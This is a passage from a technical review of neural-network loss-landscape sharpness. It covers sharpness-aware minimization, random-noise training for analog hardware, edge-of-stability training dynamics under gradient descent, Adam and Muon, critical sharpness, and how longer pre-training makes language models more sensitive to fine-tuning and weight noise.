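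### Choosing between models

Sharpness is useful for choosing a model only if it compares well with testing each model on data held back from training. Jiang and colleagues provide a way to compare the two. They ranked networks by their true generalization gaps after adding random errors with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. Over all networks, this noisy ranking had a correlation of 0.714 with the true ranking, against 0.484 for the best sharpness measure, so it ordered 86% of pairs correctly instead of 74%. When only one setting varied, sharpness did slightly better, with a correlation of 0.516 against 0.487 for the noisy ranking.

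Testing a network on only 400 held-out images gives that precision, since the standard error is 2 percentage points when the error rate is about 20%. For these classifiers, the best sharpness measure was therefore about as informative as a test on 400 labelled images when the networks differed in one setting, and less informative when they differed in several.

An engineer might need only a weaker property, that the flattest models are reliably accurate on new data even if some sharp ones are too. Andriushchenko and colleagues looked for this property and did not find it in any of their collections of models. Choosing the flattest ImageNet transformer by the raw-logit measure would tend to give one of the less accurate models.

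Sharpness would be most useful for choosing between models that held-out data cannot separate. Two language models can predict text equally well but perform differently on later tasks that nobody has yet specified. In *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2023) produced such models on simplified data sets by training beyond convergence, enlarging the model or changing the training algorithm. Among models with the same minimal pre-training loss, the flatter ones did better on the later tasks.

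In a similar case, the fine-tuned BERT models had nearly equal accuracy on ordinary questions but very different accuracy on trick questions, and sharpness did not predict the difference. Those models differed only in their random seeds, whereas Liu and colleagues changed the training or the model itself. Flatness may reflect the effects of such changes without distinguishing between repeated runs of the same training procedure.

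## Training networks to withstand weight perturbations

Some training methods try to keep the loss low throughout a neighbourhood of the weights, not only at the weights themselves. Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), which was developed to improve accuracy on new data, trains the network using a nearby point chosen for its high loss. Random-noise training chooses the nearby point at random, and hardware engineers use it to prepare networks for chips that store weights inexactly. Researchers have since tried versions of both methods on language models.

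### The SAM algorithm

Foret, Kleiner and colleagues (2020), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization*, proposed to minimise the highest loss within a distance ρ of the weights:

min over θ of [ max L(θ+δ) ], with ‖δ‖ ≤ ρ

"Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization" trains a network to minimize the highest loss within a small distance of its weights, plus an ordinary weight decay term. The paper motivates this objective with a PAC-Bayes bound that involves the average loss under random weight noise. It replaces the average with the maximum, which loosens the bound but keeps it valid.

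Finding the true maximum at every step would cost too much. SAM therefore treats the loss as linear over the distance ρ, so that the worst direction is the gradient. Each training step has four parts:

1. Draw a batch and compute the gradient g at the current weights θ.
2. Move a distance ρ uphill, to θ + ρg/‖g‖.
3. Compute the gradient there, on the same batch.
4. Return to θ and subtract the learning rate times the gradient from part 3.

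For the loss L = ½(4a² + b²), which has curvature 4 along a and 1 along b, the gradient at (a, b) = (0.1, 0.3) is (0.4, 0.3), with length 0.5. With ρ = 0.05, SAM first moves uphill by (0.04, 0.03) to (0.14, 0.33), where the gradient is (0.56, 0.33). It then applies this gradient to the original weights, and a learning rate of 0.1 takes them from (0.1, 0.3) to (0.044, 0.267). Ordinary gradient descent would take them to (0.06, 0.27). SAM's step is 40% longer than gradient descent's in the sharp direction and 10% longer in the flat one.

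SAM needs two gradients per step, and the second cannot start until the first is finished, so training takes about twice as long. Some later variants avoid this. *EMASAM* (2026), for example, replaces the first gradient with the direction from a running average of past weights to the current weights.

SAM set several accuracy records for image classifiers when it appeared. A wide residual network's error rate fell from 2.2% to 1.6% on CIFAR-10 and from 16.1% to 12.8% on CIFAR-100. Foret and colleagues let the ordinary runs use twice as many epochs, so SAM's extra computation does not explain these gains. On ImageNet, a 152-layer network reached an error rate of 19.2% after 100 epochs with SAM, compared with 20.3% after 200 epochs without it. The improvement was usually smaller in fine-tuning. It was largest when the training labels were wrong. With 80% of CIFAR-10 labels randomly flipped,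 accuracy on correctly labelled test images was 77.9% with SAM and 26.2% without.

SAM also reduced curvature. In a wide residual network without batch normalisation, the top Hessian eigenvalue at the end of training was about 24 with the ordinary method and 1.0 with SAM.

### What SAM penalises

The quadratic example has the same curvature everywhere, so it cannot show how SAM reaches flatter minima. *How Does Sharpness-Aware Minimization Minimize Sharpness?* (Wen, Ma and Li, 2022) works out the mechanism for small ρ and small learning rates, assuming that the minima form a connected surface along which the weights can drift.

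SAM never settles at the bottom of a valley, because the uphill move has length ρ however small the gradient is. In the example, b shrinks to zero while a ends up alternating between 0.0125 and −0.0125. From then on, the gradient and every uphill move point along the sharpest direction.

If the curvature varies along the valley floor, the loss is L = ½h(b)a², where b is the position along the floor. The loss is zero wherever a = 0. After the uphill move, a is about ρ or −ρ, so the slope in the b direction is about ½h′(b)ρ². Each update therefore shifts the weights slightly toward lower h, which here is the top eigenvalue. This drift takes on the order of 1/(ηρ²) steps, where η is the learning rate, or 4,000 steps with the values above.

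This result holds when every gradient uses all the training data. With batches of one example, SAM lowers the trace instead. If a network has a single output and fits an example exactly, the Hessian of that example's loss has only one nonzero eigenvalue, which is both the top eigenvalue and the trace. Lowering it for one example after another lowers the trace of the full Hessian. The two versions of SAM can therefore favour different solutions. For example, full-batch SAM favours a minimum with eigenvalues 6 and 6 over one with eigenvalues 10 and 1, while SAM with batches of one does the opposite.

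Wen and colleagues leave open what happens with the batch sizes people use in practice, because the gradient of a larger batch need not line up with the sharpest direction for that batch. When SAM computes the gradient, it ignores the fact that the uphill point moves with θ, and they also show that its behaviour depends on this shortcut. With full batches, exactly minimising the loss at the uphill point would favour minima with a low *smallest* nonzero eigenvalue. Foret and colleagues had tried including the terms that SAM omits in an early experiment and, to their surprise, got worse results.

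### Why small batches matter

When several processors share a batch, each usually computes its own uphill move from its m examples. This reduces communication between them, and Foret and colleagues found that smaller values of m tended to give better accuracy on new data. *Unveiling m-Sharpness Through the Structure of Stochastic Gradient Noise* (Luo, Harandi and colleagues, 2025) reports that an uphill move computed from the full training set brings little or no improvement.

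Their explanation is simplest for a version of SAM whose uphill move is ρg instead of a step of fixed length. For m examples with gradient g_m and Hessian H_m, the gradient at the uphill point is approximately g_m + ρH_m g_m. This is also the gradient of L_m + (ρ/2)‖g_m‖², where L_m is the loss on those examples. Averaged over random draws, the method therefore behaves as if it were minimising

L(θ) + (ρ/2)‖g‖² + (ρ/2m) Tr(V)

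where V is the covariance matrix of the gradients of single examples. Reducing m from 128 to 16 makes the last term eight times as large, and using the full training set for the uphill move removes it. Near a minimum, Luo and colleagues argue, V is close to the Hessian, so the last term penalises the trace. That step may not always hold. In the networks with uneven label noise that Xu and colleagues studied, the solution with the least gradient noise was not the flattest.

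*VASSO* (2025) reports a counterexample to this pattern, in which performance fell as m became smaller, even with careful tuning of ρ. It also argues that gradient variance cannot explain the pattern, because SAM does worse when the uphill move and the update use different batches of the same size. Li, Tao and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Random Weight Perturbation for Efficiently Improving Generalization*, measured this effect by training ResNet-18, an 18-layer residual network, on CIFAR-100. Accuracy was 80.48% with the same batch and 78.30% with different batches, close to the 78.10% from ordinary training.

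But the formula predicts this loss. If the two batches are independent, the average of H_m g_m is Hg, and the term with V disappears. The variance helps only when the same examples determine both the uphill move and the update.

Lower curvature alone does not explain SAM's accuracy either. *On the Maximum Hessian Eigenvalue and Generalization* (2022) trained networks with several values of ρ. With small batches, a larger ρ lowered the top eigenvalue and raised test accuracy. With large batches, it still lowered the top eigenvalue, but accuracy stayed the same or fell slightly.

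### Training with random noise

Random-noise training minimises the average loss around the weights. When the noise is small, this amounts to penalising the trace of the Hessian. Each step adds fresh noise to the weights, computes one gradient at the noisy weights and applies it to the original ones. Drawing the noise requires almost no computation, so training takes about as long as usual.

The noise has to be large to have much effect. For a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, Li and colleagues found that random noise had to move the weights roughly 100 times as far as SAM's uphill step to raise the training loss by the same amount. If curvature alone caused the increase, the loss surface would be about 10,000 times as curved along SAM's step as it is on average across all directions. Noise this large also makes it harder for training to converge to a low loss.

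To reduce this problem, Li and colleagues averaged the gradient at the noisy weights with a gradient at the original weights. Neither gradient depends on the other, so two processors can compute them at the same time. The table gives accuracy on test images.

| Training method | Gradients per step | Training time | ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | ResNet-50, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1 | 1× | 78.10% | 76.62% |
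| Random noise | 1 | 1× | 80.21% | 76.77% |
| SAM | 2 | 2× | 80.48% | 77.15% |
| Noisy and original gradients averaged | 2 | 1× with parallel processors | 81.18% | 77.82% |

Random noise alone nearly matched SAM on CIFAR-100 but gave less than a third of SAM's gain on ImageNet. On CIFAR-10 it did not clearly help any of four networks. The averaged method also uses two batches per step, but the extra data seems to matter little. In a refined version, using the same batch twice lowered accuracy only from 81.38% to 81.14%.

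Training with random noise and training with SAM protect against different kinds of damage. In plots along random directions, networks trained with random noise looked flatter than those trained with SAM, but their Hessians had much larger top eigenvalues. Random noise lowers the average damage but can leave a few sharp directions in place. These directions matter little if later errors are also random, because random errors rarely point along them.

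### Hardware that corrupts weights

Analog in-memory chips store weights as the conductances of memory devices and use the same devices to multiply the weights by the inputs. Rasch, Mackin and colleagues (2023) explain in *Hardware-aware training for large-scale and diverse deep learning inference workloads* that this saves energy but gives only approximate results. The devices never take exactly the intended conductance, that conductance then drifts over time, and the circuits add noise.

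The usual remedy is to simulate the errors during training. *Optimised weight programming for analogue memory-based deep neural networks* describes adding new noise to the weights in every batch, matching the strength and character of the errors that occur when the devices store a weight. The simulation also limits the precision of the signals between layers. It leaves out conductance drift because drift depends on the time since the chip was programmed, which is hard to build into a training loss.

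Training a network under simulated noise can recover much of the accuracy lost to weight perturbations. In *Efficient transformer adaptation for analog in-memory computing via low-rank adapters* (2024), the language model Llama 3.1 8B scored 37.98% on a reasoning test under simulated analog noise. Training a small set of added weights under the noise raised this to 70.74%, still about 15 points below the digital version. But *AnalogNAS-Bench* (2025) found designs that fell from above 90% accuracy to below 20% under noise and stayed below 40% even after noise-aware training. *A Controlled Diagnostic Study of Hardware-Induced Distortions in Hardware-Aware Training* (2026) notes that existing methods give little insight into when training can compensate for hardware errors.

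Engineers have generally matched the training noise to the errors they expect. In *Incorruptible Neural Networks*, Jacobson, Feinberg and colleagues (2026) asked whether this is the best choice and whether sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) would do better. They added normally distributed noise scaled to the largest weight in each filter, so σ here is a relative noise level. This scaling reflects the limited range of conductances a device can hold, and it means that scaling up a network's weights also scales up the noise.

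The table shows test accuracy for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, averaged over three trained networks and ten draws of noise for each.

| Training method | No noise | σ = 0.02 | σ = 0.03 | σ = 0.05 | σ = 0.07 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 79.31% | 77.24% | 71.95% | 56.21% | 47.09% |
| SAM, ρ = 0.2 | 81.15% | 78.71% | 75.27% | 64.36% | 53.61% |
| SAM, ρ = 0.3 | 80.27% | 79.12% | 76.82% | 66.51% | 52.93% |
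| SAM, ρ = 0.8 | 72.34% | 71.04% | 66.98% | 50.85% | 19.02% |
| Random noise, σ = 0.05 | 78.69% | 77.65% | 76.26% | 70.43% | 56.55% |
| Random noise, σ = 0.08 | 77.05% | 76.24% | 75.15% | 70.96% | 61.36% |

SAM did best under weak noise, and random-noise training did best under strong noise. The same pattern held for residual networks with 9 to 50 layers and for three wider ones. Jacobson and colleagues kept the weights from whichever epoch had the highest noisy test accuracy, so all the figures are probably a little optimistic.

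Training with more noise than the network would later face gave the best random-noise result at every noise level. The advantage was negligible at σ = 0.02, but at σ = 0.07, training with noise of 0.08 gave 61.36%, compared with 59.39% for matched noise. Jacobson and colleagues derive a PAC-Bayes bound in which more training noise raises the training loss but shrinks the allowance for unrepresentative data, so the best total may come from training with more noise than the network is expected to face. Their experiment on Tiny-ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, supports this. When tested at σ = 0.05, a network trained with noise of 0.08 fit its training images less well than one trained with noise of 0.04 (68% compared with 82%) but scored higher on test images (54% compared with 49%).

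The noise used in training does not need to match the distribution of the test noise exactly. Jacobson and colleagues tested networks with Laplace noise, which produces extreme values more often than normal noise, and found that training with normal noise worked almost as well as training with Laplace noise. At the strongest noise level, the best accuracy was 68.00% after training with normal noise, 68.27% with Laplace noise, and 62.25% with SAM.

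### Vanishing gradients under strong perturbations

At ρ = 0.8, SAM did worse than ordinary training at every noise level, although a larger ρ would be expected to help it withstand stronger noise. Jacobson and colleagues attribute this to the size of the gradient at the uphill point. The gradient there is much larger than at a point reached by random noise, even though SAM's move is far shorter. Training against SAM's perturbation therefore drives the weights quickly into flat regions, where gradients are small and the weights hardly move. If this happens early, training stalls before it reaches a low loss. Random noise has a similar but milder effect. The networks that Galli and colleagues trained with very large steps failed in a similar way, stuck in regions that were flat because the networks had learned little.

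The problem is worst in the first epochs, when the gradients at the perturbed points are smallest and the learning rate is highest. Jacobson and colleagues therefore started with no perturbation and increased its size to a maximum during training. In the version that usually worked best, the standard deviation of the noise, σ, grew linearly. For SAM, the best maximum ρ at the strongest noise level was 1.0, reached after about a quarter of training. Random-noise training worked best when the increase took a little more than half of training.

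At σ = 0.07, the gradual increase raised accuracy from 53.61% to 60.24% for SAM and from 61.36% to 65.27% for random noise. At σ = 0.02, the gains were below one percentage point. With random noise, the improvement was about 4.5 points for a 50-layer residual network but only 1 point for a wide 16-layer one. Jacobson and colleagues attribute this difference to the wide network's smoother landscape.

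### Accuracy and noise tolerance

Whether accuracy and noise tolerance improve together depends on the training method. With SAM they mostly do. Across values of ρ, the networks that were most accurate without noise also tended to be most accurate with it. Part of SAM's advantage under weak noise comes from its higher accuracy without noise. At σ = 0.02, SAM with ρ = 0.2 lost 2.4 points of accuracy and ordinary training lost 2.1, so this SAM network was still more accurate but no more tolerant of noise.

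In the same experiments, raising the random noise used in training from zero to 0.08 lowered noise-free accuracy by 2.3 points but raised accuracy at σ = 0.07 by 14.3 points. The drop in noise-free accuracy conflicts with the results of Li and colleagues, who found that training with random noise raised it by about two points for the same kind of network on the same data. They scaled the noise differently, increased it gradually and altered the training images more heavily, and it is not clear which of these changes explains the conflicting results.

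Noise tolerance can also fall while accuracy improves within a single ordinary training run. Accuracy without noise rose until the end, while accuracy at σ = 0.05 peaked earlier and then declined. SAM delayed this decline but did not prevent it. Its gradient kept a substantial component along the ordinary gradient, so further training still moved the weights toward the kind of minimum that ordinary training finds. In training with strong random noise, the gradient was nearly perpendicular to the ordinary gradient by the end, and accuracy at σ = 0.05 did not decline.

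Jacobson and colleagues also simulated two real types of memory, resistive memory (RRAM) and a kind of flash memory called SONOS. The typical weight error was about ten times as large on RRAM as on SONOS. On RRAM, ordinary training gave 65.61% accuracy, the best SAM network 68.42% and the best network trained with random noise 74.33%. Gradually increasing the perturbation helped random-noise training slightly but lowered SAM's accuracy to 66.16%. On SONOS, ordinary training gave 79.31%, the same as without noise. SAM reached 80.84%, and random-noise training gave 78.95%, slightly less than ordinary training. Hardware this accurate does not need a noise-tolerant network, and SAM's lead on SONOS is the same kind of gain it brings on a digital chip.

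## How the learning rate limits sharpness

Sharpness-aware minimization adds a step that lowers sharpness. Ordinary gradient descent also limits sharpness, because it becomes unstable where the curvature is too high for the learning rate.

### The stability threshold

Along a single direction with curvature λ, the loss is L = ½λx², where x is the distance from the minimum. The slope is λx, so a step with learning rate η gives

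x_new = x − ηλx = (1 − ηλ)x

On a quadratic loss with curvature λ, each step of gradient descent with learning rate η multiplies the displacement from the minimum by 1 − ηλ. The distance shrinks only if this factor lies between −1 and 1, which for positive curvature means λ < 2/η. Above that threshold, each step overshoots the minimum and lands further away on the other side. With a learning rate of 0.01, the threshold is 200. At a curvature of 190, the factor is −0.9, and after 50 steps only 0.5% of the distance is left. At 210, the factor is −1.1, and after 50 steps the distance is 117 times as large.

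With many weights, a quadratic loss splits into a separate one-dimensional problem for each eigenvector of the Hessian. Each step of gradient descent multiplies the displacement from the critical point along an eigenvector by 1 − ηλ, where η is the learning rate and λ is the eigenvalue. A single eigenvalue above 2/η is therefore enough to make training diverge. A negative eigenvalue makes this factor larger than 1 at any learning rate, so the weights move farther from the critical point in that direction with every step.

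### Training at the edge of stability

The loss of a real network is not quadratic, and training does not simply diverge at the threshold. In *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021) tracked sharpness during full-batch gradient descent, which uses all the training data for every gradient. One of their networks had two hidden layers and learned to classify 5,000 CIFAR-10 images. At a learning rate of 1/300, its sharpness rose almost continually but never reached the threshold of 600. They call this rise progressive sharpening.

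At a learning rate of 0.01, sharpness reached the threshold of 200. The weights then swung back and forth along the top eigenvector, and the swings grew as the quadratic formula predicts. After about 215 steps, they were large enough to make the loss spike. But the loss then kept falling, unevenly, while sharpness hovered at or just above 200, a regime called the edge of stability.

In a training run where sharpness had settled at 200, Cohen and colleagues cut the learning rate from 2/200 to 2/300. Sharpness immediately began to rise again and stopped at the new threshold of 300, which showed that the old threshold had been limiting it.

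Training can be very slow if sharpness has to stay below the threshold throughout. For a 19-layer classifier called VGG, sharpness climbed from 6.3 to 2,227.6 along the path computed for infinitely small steps. A learning rate low enough to remain stable on that path would need at least 16,622 steps. Training at a rate of 0.16, for which the threshold is 12.5, took 329 steps.

The same pattern appeared in many other networks, including a transformer trained on text. Sharpening was weaker in wide or shallow networks and on easy tasks. With the log-likelihood loss, sharpness usually dropped at the end of training, when the classifier was confident about its training examples. Cohen and colleagues do not know why progressive sharpening happens. Their precise rule applies only to full-batch training. With small batches, sharpness tends to stay lower and does not settle at a value that can be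 predicted from the learning rate alone.

### Why training does not diverge

Damian, Nichani and Lee (2022), in *Self-Stabilization*, explain the edge of stability by adding the third-order term to the expansion of the loss. Let x be the displacement along the top eigenvector and y the amount by which sharpness exceeds 2/η. Then approximately

x_new = −(1 + ηy)x

y_new = y + η(α − βx²/2)

where α is the strength of progressive sharpening and β is the squared length of the gradient of sharpness. While x is tiny, sharpness rises by ηα per step. Once it passes the threshold, y is positive and the swings grow. When x exceeds √(2α/β), the last term outweighs α and sharpness falls. This eventually makes y negative, the swings shrink, and the cycle starts again.

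Gradient descent displaces the weights from the valley floor by overshooting it, and SAM does so with its uphill step. In both cases, the displacement produces a force that lowers sharpness.

Suppose the learning rate η is 0.01, α is 100 and β is a million. Sharpness then rises by 1 per step while the swings are small, and the two forces balance when the swings reach 0.014. Swings of that size add only 0.02 to the loss, so training can make progress in all the other directions. Over longer periods, gradient descent behaves roughly as if it were minimising the loss while keeping sharpness at or below 2/η.

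Damian and colleagues tested their equations on two small image classifiers and a two-layer transformer, and the predicted loss and sharpness closely matched the measured values. Some other runs, especially those with logistic loss, needed a more general version of the equations. The theory assumes progressive sharpening without explaining it, and covers only the case where a single eigenvalue is at the threshold. In practice several eigenvalues reach the threshold one after another, and the motion then looks much more chaotic.

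### The threshold for Adam

Adam steps along a running average of past gradients and divides each weight's step by the typical size of that weight's recent gradients. If P is the diagonal matrix of these sizes, the threshold applies to the top eigenvalue of P^(−1/2) H P^(−1/2), the preconditioned sharpness. Kalra and colleagues derive the threshold with weight decay of strength γ, treating P as constant:

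(2/η − γ) (1 + β₁)/(1 − β₁)

Here β₁ is the share of the running average that carries over from one step to the next. At the common value of 0.9 and without weight decay, the threshold is 38/η. Weight decay hardly changes it. With a learning rate of 0.001, setting γ = 0.1 lowers it from 38,000 to 37,998. For plain gradient descent, the threshold is 2/η − γ.

Cohen, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive Gradient Methods at the Edge of Stability*, found that preconditioned sharpness settled at Adam's threshold in full-batch training, but raw sharpness often kept rising. When the weights start to oscillate, their gradients grow, which increases Adam's preconditioner P. This lowers the preconditioned sharpness and ends the oscillation without reducing the raw sharpness. At higher learning rates, the weights sometimes moved to a flatter region instead. Adam ended at much sharper solutions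 than gradient descent with momentum at the same training speed. *A Rod Flow Model for Adam at the Edge of Stability* (2026) suggests that the higher threshold and this ability to adapt may together explain why Adam is so forgiving.

Adam's learning rate therefore does not cap the curvature that determines a network's sensitivity to equal noise on every weight. A noise test that matched Adam's scaling would give each weight noise proportional to 1/√P_i, so weights whose gradients are usually large would receive the least.

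### How often language models train at the edge

In *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?*, Cai, Huang and colleagues (2026) examined more than 3,000 checkpoints from over 100 pre-training runs. The runs mostly used Adam, and the models had 43 to 787 million weights. At each checkpoint, they replaced the loss with its quadratic approximation and simulated further training at a range of learning rates. The Hessian always had some negative eigenvalues, which would make the simulation diverge at any learning rate, so they added just enough curvature to cancel them. They defined the critical learning rate as the lowest rate at which the weights still diverged.

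At many checkpoints the critical rate was close to the learning rate in use, as expected at the edge of stability. But training left the edge when batches were small or after a large enough cut in the learning rate. After such a cut, the critical rate stayed well above the new learning rate for the rest of the run, unlike in the 2021 experiment, where sharpness soon rose to the new threshold. At a peak learning rate of 0.04, training went far past the edge, with a critical rate only about a tenth of the actual rate, and the model finished with a higher loss.

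### Critical sharpness

Kalra and colleagues wanted a measure of curvature that is cheap enough for large models. Hessian-vector products are often incompatible with the fast attention code used in training, and the top eigenvalue can take hundreds of them. Their measure, critical sharpness, needs only values of the loss. Let Δθ be the optimiser's update direction, so that a step takes the weights from θ to θ − ηΔθ. The critical learning rate is the smallest one at which the step raises the loss, and critical sharpness is

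λ_c = 2/η_c, with η_c = inf{ η > 0 : L(θ − ηΔθ) > L(θ) }

The search starts from a guess and doubles or halves it until the loss crosses its starting value. It then bisects the remaining interval until the ends differ by less than a sixteenth. With a good guess from a previous step, this takes five or six forward passes, which compute the loss on a batch without its gradient.

Under the second-order expansion, the loss returns to its starting value when η = 2/λ_dir, where

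λ_dir = ΔθᵀHΔθ / Δθᵀg

For gradient descent, Δθ is the gradient g, and this directional sharpness is a weighted average of the Hessian's eigenvalues:

λ_dir = Σ_i c_i² λ_i / Σ_i c_i²

The weight c_i² is the squared component of the gradient along eigenvector i. The weighted average λ_dir can never exceed the top eigenvalue, and equals it only if the gradient points entirely along the sharpest direction. If the gradient points equally along two directions with curvatures 100 and 0.01, λ_dir is 50. A single step then raises the loss only at learning rates above 0.04, although repeated steps diverge above the classical threshold of 0.02. The gap was much wider in earlier experiments that Kalra and colleagues cite, where the critical learning rate reached 40 divided by the top eigenvalue, or 20 times the classical threshold.

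In a GPT-style model with about 100 million weights, critical sharpness followed the preconditioned sharpness through warmup, the constant-rate period and decay, but usually stayed somewhat below it. The two differed more in small image classifiers trained with full batches, where the top eigenvalue rose steadily while critical sharpness remained almost constant at first and then jumped to the threshold.

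Kalra and colleagues then measured critical sharpness at public checkpoints of OLMo-2 7B. It fell quickly early in training, in line with the early move to flatter regions in smaller language models. It then rose through the rest of pre-training and through mid-training, a further stage on 50 billion tokens of selected text. The learning rate was falling for nearly all of this time, which raised the threshold and left room for sharpness to increase.

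These measurements show progressive sharpening in a model of this size, but they don't show whether it trained at the edge of stability. The batches were about 60 times smaller than in the original training, which changes the stability threshold. Kalra and colleagues also had no access to Adam's original running averages, so they rebuilt them over 100 steps with the weights held fixed.

### Measuring one loss along another's update

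Fine-tuning to reduce a new loss L₂ may raise the pre-training loss L₁. To measure this risk, Kalra and colleagues take the update direction from L₂ and search for the smallest learning rate at which a step in that direction raises L₁. The relative critical sharpness is two divided by this critical learning rate. A step with a larger learning rate leaves what they call the pre-trained basin, where L₁ remains low.

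The measure combines the curvature of L₁ with disagreement between the two gradients, so a high value does not necessarily mean that L₁ curves steeply. To second order, the measure is ΔθᵀH₁Δθ / Δθᵀg₁, which also grows when the update is nearly perpendicular to the pre-training gradient g₁. If the update initially increases L₁, the critical rate is zero and the measure is infinite.

Kalra and colleagues measured relative critical sharpness in OLMo-2 7B using mixtures of mathematics and DCLM, the web text used in its pre-training. When the mixture was mostly mathematics, relative critical sharpness was about ten times as high for DCLM as for the other test sets. Adding DCLM lowered the DCLM value, but when almost no mathematics was left, the values for mathematics and other tasks rose. The curves crossed at around 70% DCLM, and this mixture allowed the largest step that raised none of the losses.

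They then trained the model on one billion tokens with different mixtures and learning rates. The two benchmarks responded in opposite ways:

- GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, generally improved most with little DCLM and a high learning rate, outside the pre-trained basin.
- MMLU, a broad set of multiple-choice questions, did best inside the basin and could fall below its starting score outside it.

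The best compromise was a learning rate of 0.00003 and 60% DCLM, close to the 70% suggested by the one-step measurements. For the full mid-training mixture, the measure also suggested about 60%, while OLMo-2's developers used 47%. Kalra and colleagues did not train a model to test this prediction.

### What changes with Muon

In the one-weight example, when λ = 2/η, a step leaves the loss unchanged, the next step exactly reverses that step, and training is on the boundary of divergence. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) show in *Muon Sublates the Edge of Stability in LLM Pretraining* that these three things no longer occur together under Muon, an increasingly common optimiser for language models. A weight matrix's gradient is itself a matrix, and its singular values give its strength in different directions. Muon sets all of these values to about 1, so weak directions get steps as large as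 strong ones.

Chen and colleagues mostly studied Muon without momentum, in language models with 22 million, 130 million and one billion weights. They measured two kinds of curvature. Generalized sharpness is the highest curvature along any step of the size Muon takes, divided by the steepest fall in loss possible with a step of that size. Effective curvature has the same denominator but measures curvature along the steps Muon actually takes. On average, a step leaves the loss unchanged when effective curvature equals 2ρ/η, where η is the learning rate and ρ is the share of the steepest possible fall that remains when the gradient comes from a small batch.

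In the 130-million-weight model, generalized sharpness still approached 2/η, and the loss still fell over long periods although single steps had almost no effect on average. But effective curvature was far lower than generalized sharpness. At one checkpoint with a learning rate of 0.04, 2/η was 50, but effective curvature was 14.7, just below the balance point of 15.1.

Successive steps were also nearly perpendicular rather than opposite. The cosine between them, which is −1 for an exact reversal, had a median between −0.048 and −0.032 in four runs. Random vectors in a space with so many dimensions are nearly perpendicular too, so Chen and colleagues checked whether the random choice of batches explained the result. In a small transformer with its weights held fixed, updates from different batches had slightly positive cosines, while successive training steps averaged about −0.03, so the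 random choice of batches did not explain the weak reversal. With momentum, the median in the 130-million-weight model was 0.712, meaning successive steps pointed largely the same way, yet effective curvature remained near its balance point.

A learning rate above the balance point can still be useful. When Chen and colleagues doubled the rate at the checkpoint above, a single step raised the loss by 0.133 on average. Within 1,000 steps, the average change was close to zero again. After the final learning-rate decay, the model had a lower validation loss than the one whose rate they had not doubled.

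### Update directions and random directions

Critical sharpness and the random-noise test both measure the loss after moving the weights, but critical sharpness moves them along a gradient step, while the test moves them in a random direction. In the network with a million weights, where ten eigenvalues are 100 and the rest are 0.001, the average curvature along a random direction is 0.002. If 1% of the gradient's squared length lies in the ten sharp directions, the curvature along a gradient step is about 1, which is 500 times as high.

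An update normally points downhill, so the loss falls before it rises and the critical learning rate is well defined. But a random direction points uphill about half the time, and then even the smallest step raises the loss. The noise test therefore averages over many draws instead of looking for the step size at which the loss first rises.

Critical sharpness can therefore increase while noise sensitivity stays the same. If the share of the gradient in the sharp directions grew from 1% to 10%, critical sharpness would rise about tenfold even if the Hessian did not change. The rise in critical sharpness in OLMo-2 7B does not by itself show that random noise would damage later checkpoints more than earlier ones.

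The 2/η threshold limits only the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, while the average damage from noise depends on the sum of all the eigenvalues. The threshold therefore does not determine noise sensitivity, even under plain gradient descent. With a million weights, a threshold of 200 and no negative eigenvalues, the sum of the eigenvalues could be anywhere from 200 to 200 million at the edge of stability. Researchers need to test directly whether longer pre-training makes a language model more fragile, by adding noise to the weights or fine-tuning the model.

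## Language models that grow more sensitive with longer pre-training

A language model's loss usually keeps falling as it trains on more text, so developers train small models far beyond 20 tokens per weight, roughly the ratio that makes the best use of a fixed amount of computation. Llama-3 8B, for example, trained on 15 trillion tokens, or almost 1,900 per weight. But Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) found in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* that the extra pre-training can make a model perform worse after fine-tuning, an effect they call catastrophic overtraining. They attribute it to forgetting, the loss of abilities from pre-training when the weights later change, which becomes more severe the longer pre-training lasts.

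### Fine-tuning checkpoints of OLMo-1B

OLMo-1B is an open model with about a billion weights, and its developers published checkpoints from throughout its pre-training. Springer and colleagues fine-tuned six of these checkpoints on instructions paired with good responses, a step called instruction tuning that teaches a model to answer requests instead of continuing text. For each checkpoint, they tried seven learning rates and kept the one that led to the best responses.

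Before fine-tuning, more pre-training improved scores on every test. After fine-tuning, the checkpoint pre-trained on 3 trillion tokens scored lower than the one pre-trained on 2.3 trillion, by up to 3% on AlpacaEval, in which another language model judges the responses, and by about 2% on standard multiple-choice tests. Overall, it was no better than a checkpoint with half as much pre-training. When the model was fine-tuned to answer questions about images, longer pre-training kept improving that skill, but scores on some language tests fell.

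The decline did not appear in OLMo-2 7B up to 3 trillion tokens, or about 430 tokens per weight. In OLMo-1B it began at around 2.5 trillion, or about 2,500 per weight. The larger model may not have trained for long enough to show the decline, although nobody has shown that tokens per weight determines when it begins. A model can also become more sensitive without getting worse after fine-tuning, as long as it improves faster than the damage from fine-tuning grows. Kalra and colleagues found that critical sharpness did rise in OLMo-2 7B.

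Springer and colleagues point out a flaw in these comparisons. All the checkpoints of a model come from a single run with a falling learning rate, so later checkpoints have been trained on more tokens but also have a lower learning rate.

### Adding noise to models trained for different lengths

To remove this difference, they pre-trained models with 15, 30 and 90 million weights, not counting embeddings, on between 4 and 128 billion tokens of web text. Each token budget had its own run, and every run had the same peak learning rate and ended at a rate of zero. In the longest run, the 30-million-weight model trained on more than 4,000 tokens per weight.

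They then added Gaussian noise to the weights. In each layer, the noise had a standard deviation equal to a constant γ times the typical size of that layer's weights at random initialization, so the amount of noise did not depend on how long the model had trained.

For any fixed γ, the rise in perplexity grew steadily with the number of pre-training tokens. The rise in loss grew even more strongly. Loss is the logarithm of perplexity, so the same rise in perplexity adds more loss for models trained longer, which start from a lower perplexity. For example, going from 30 to 33 adds 0.095 to the loss, while going from 20 to 23 adds 0.14.

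As the number of training tokens grows, the perplexity of the noisy model follows a U-shaped curve. It falls at first because the original model improves faster than the damage from noise grows. Beyond some token budget the damage grows faster, and the noisy perplexity rises even though the original model is still improving. Larger noise makes this rise start at a smaller token budget, while with small noise it may not start within the longest run.

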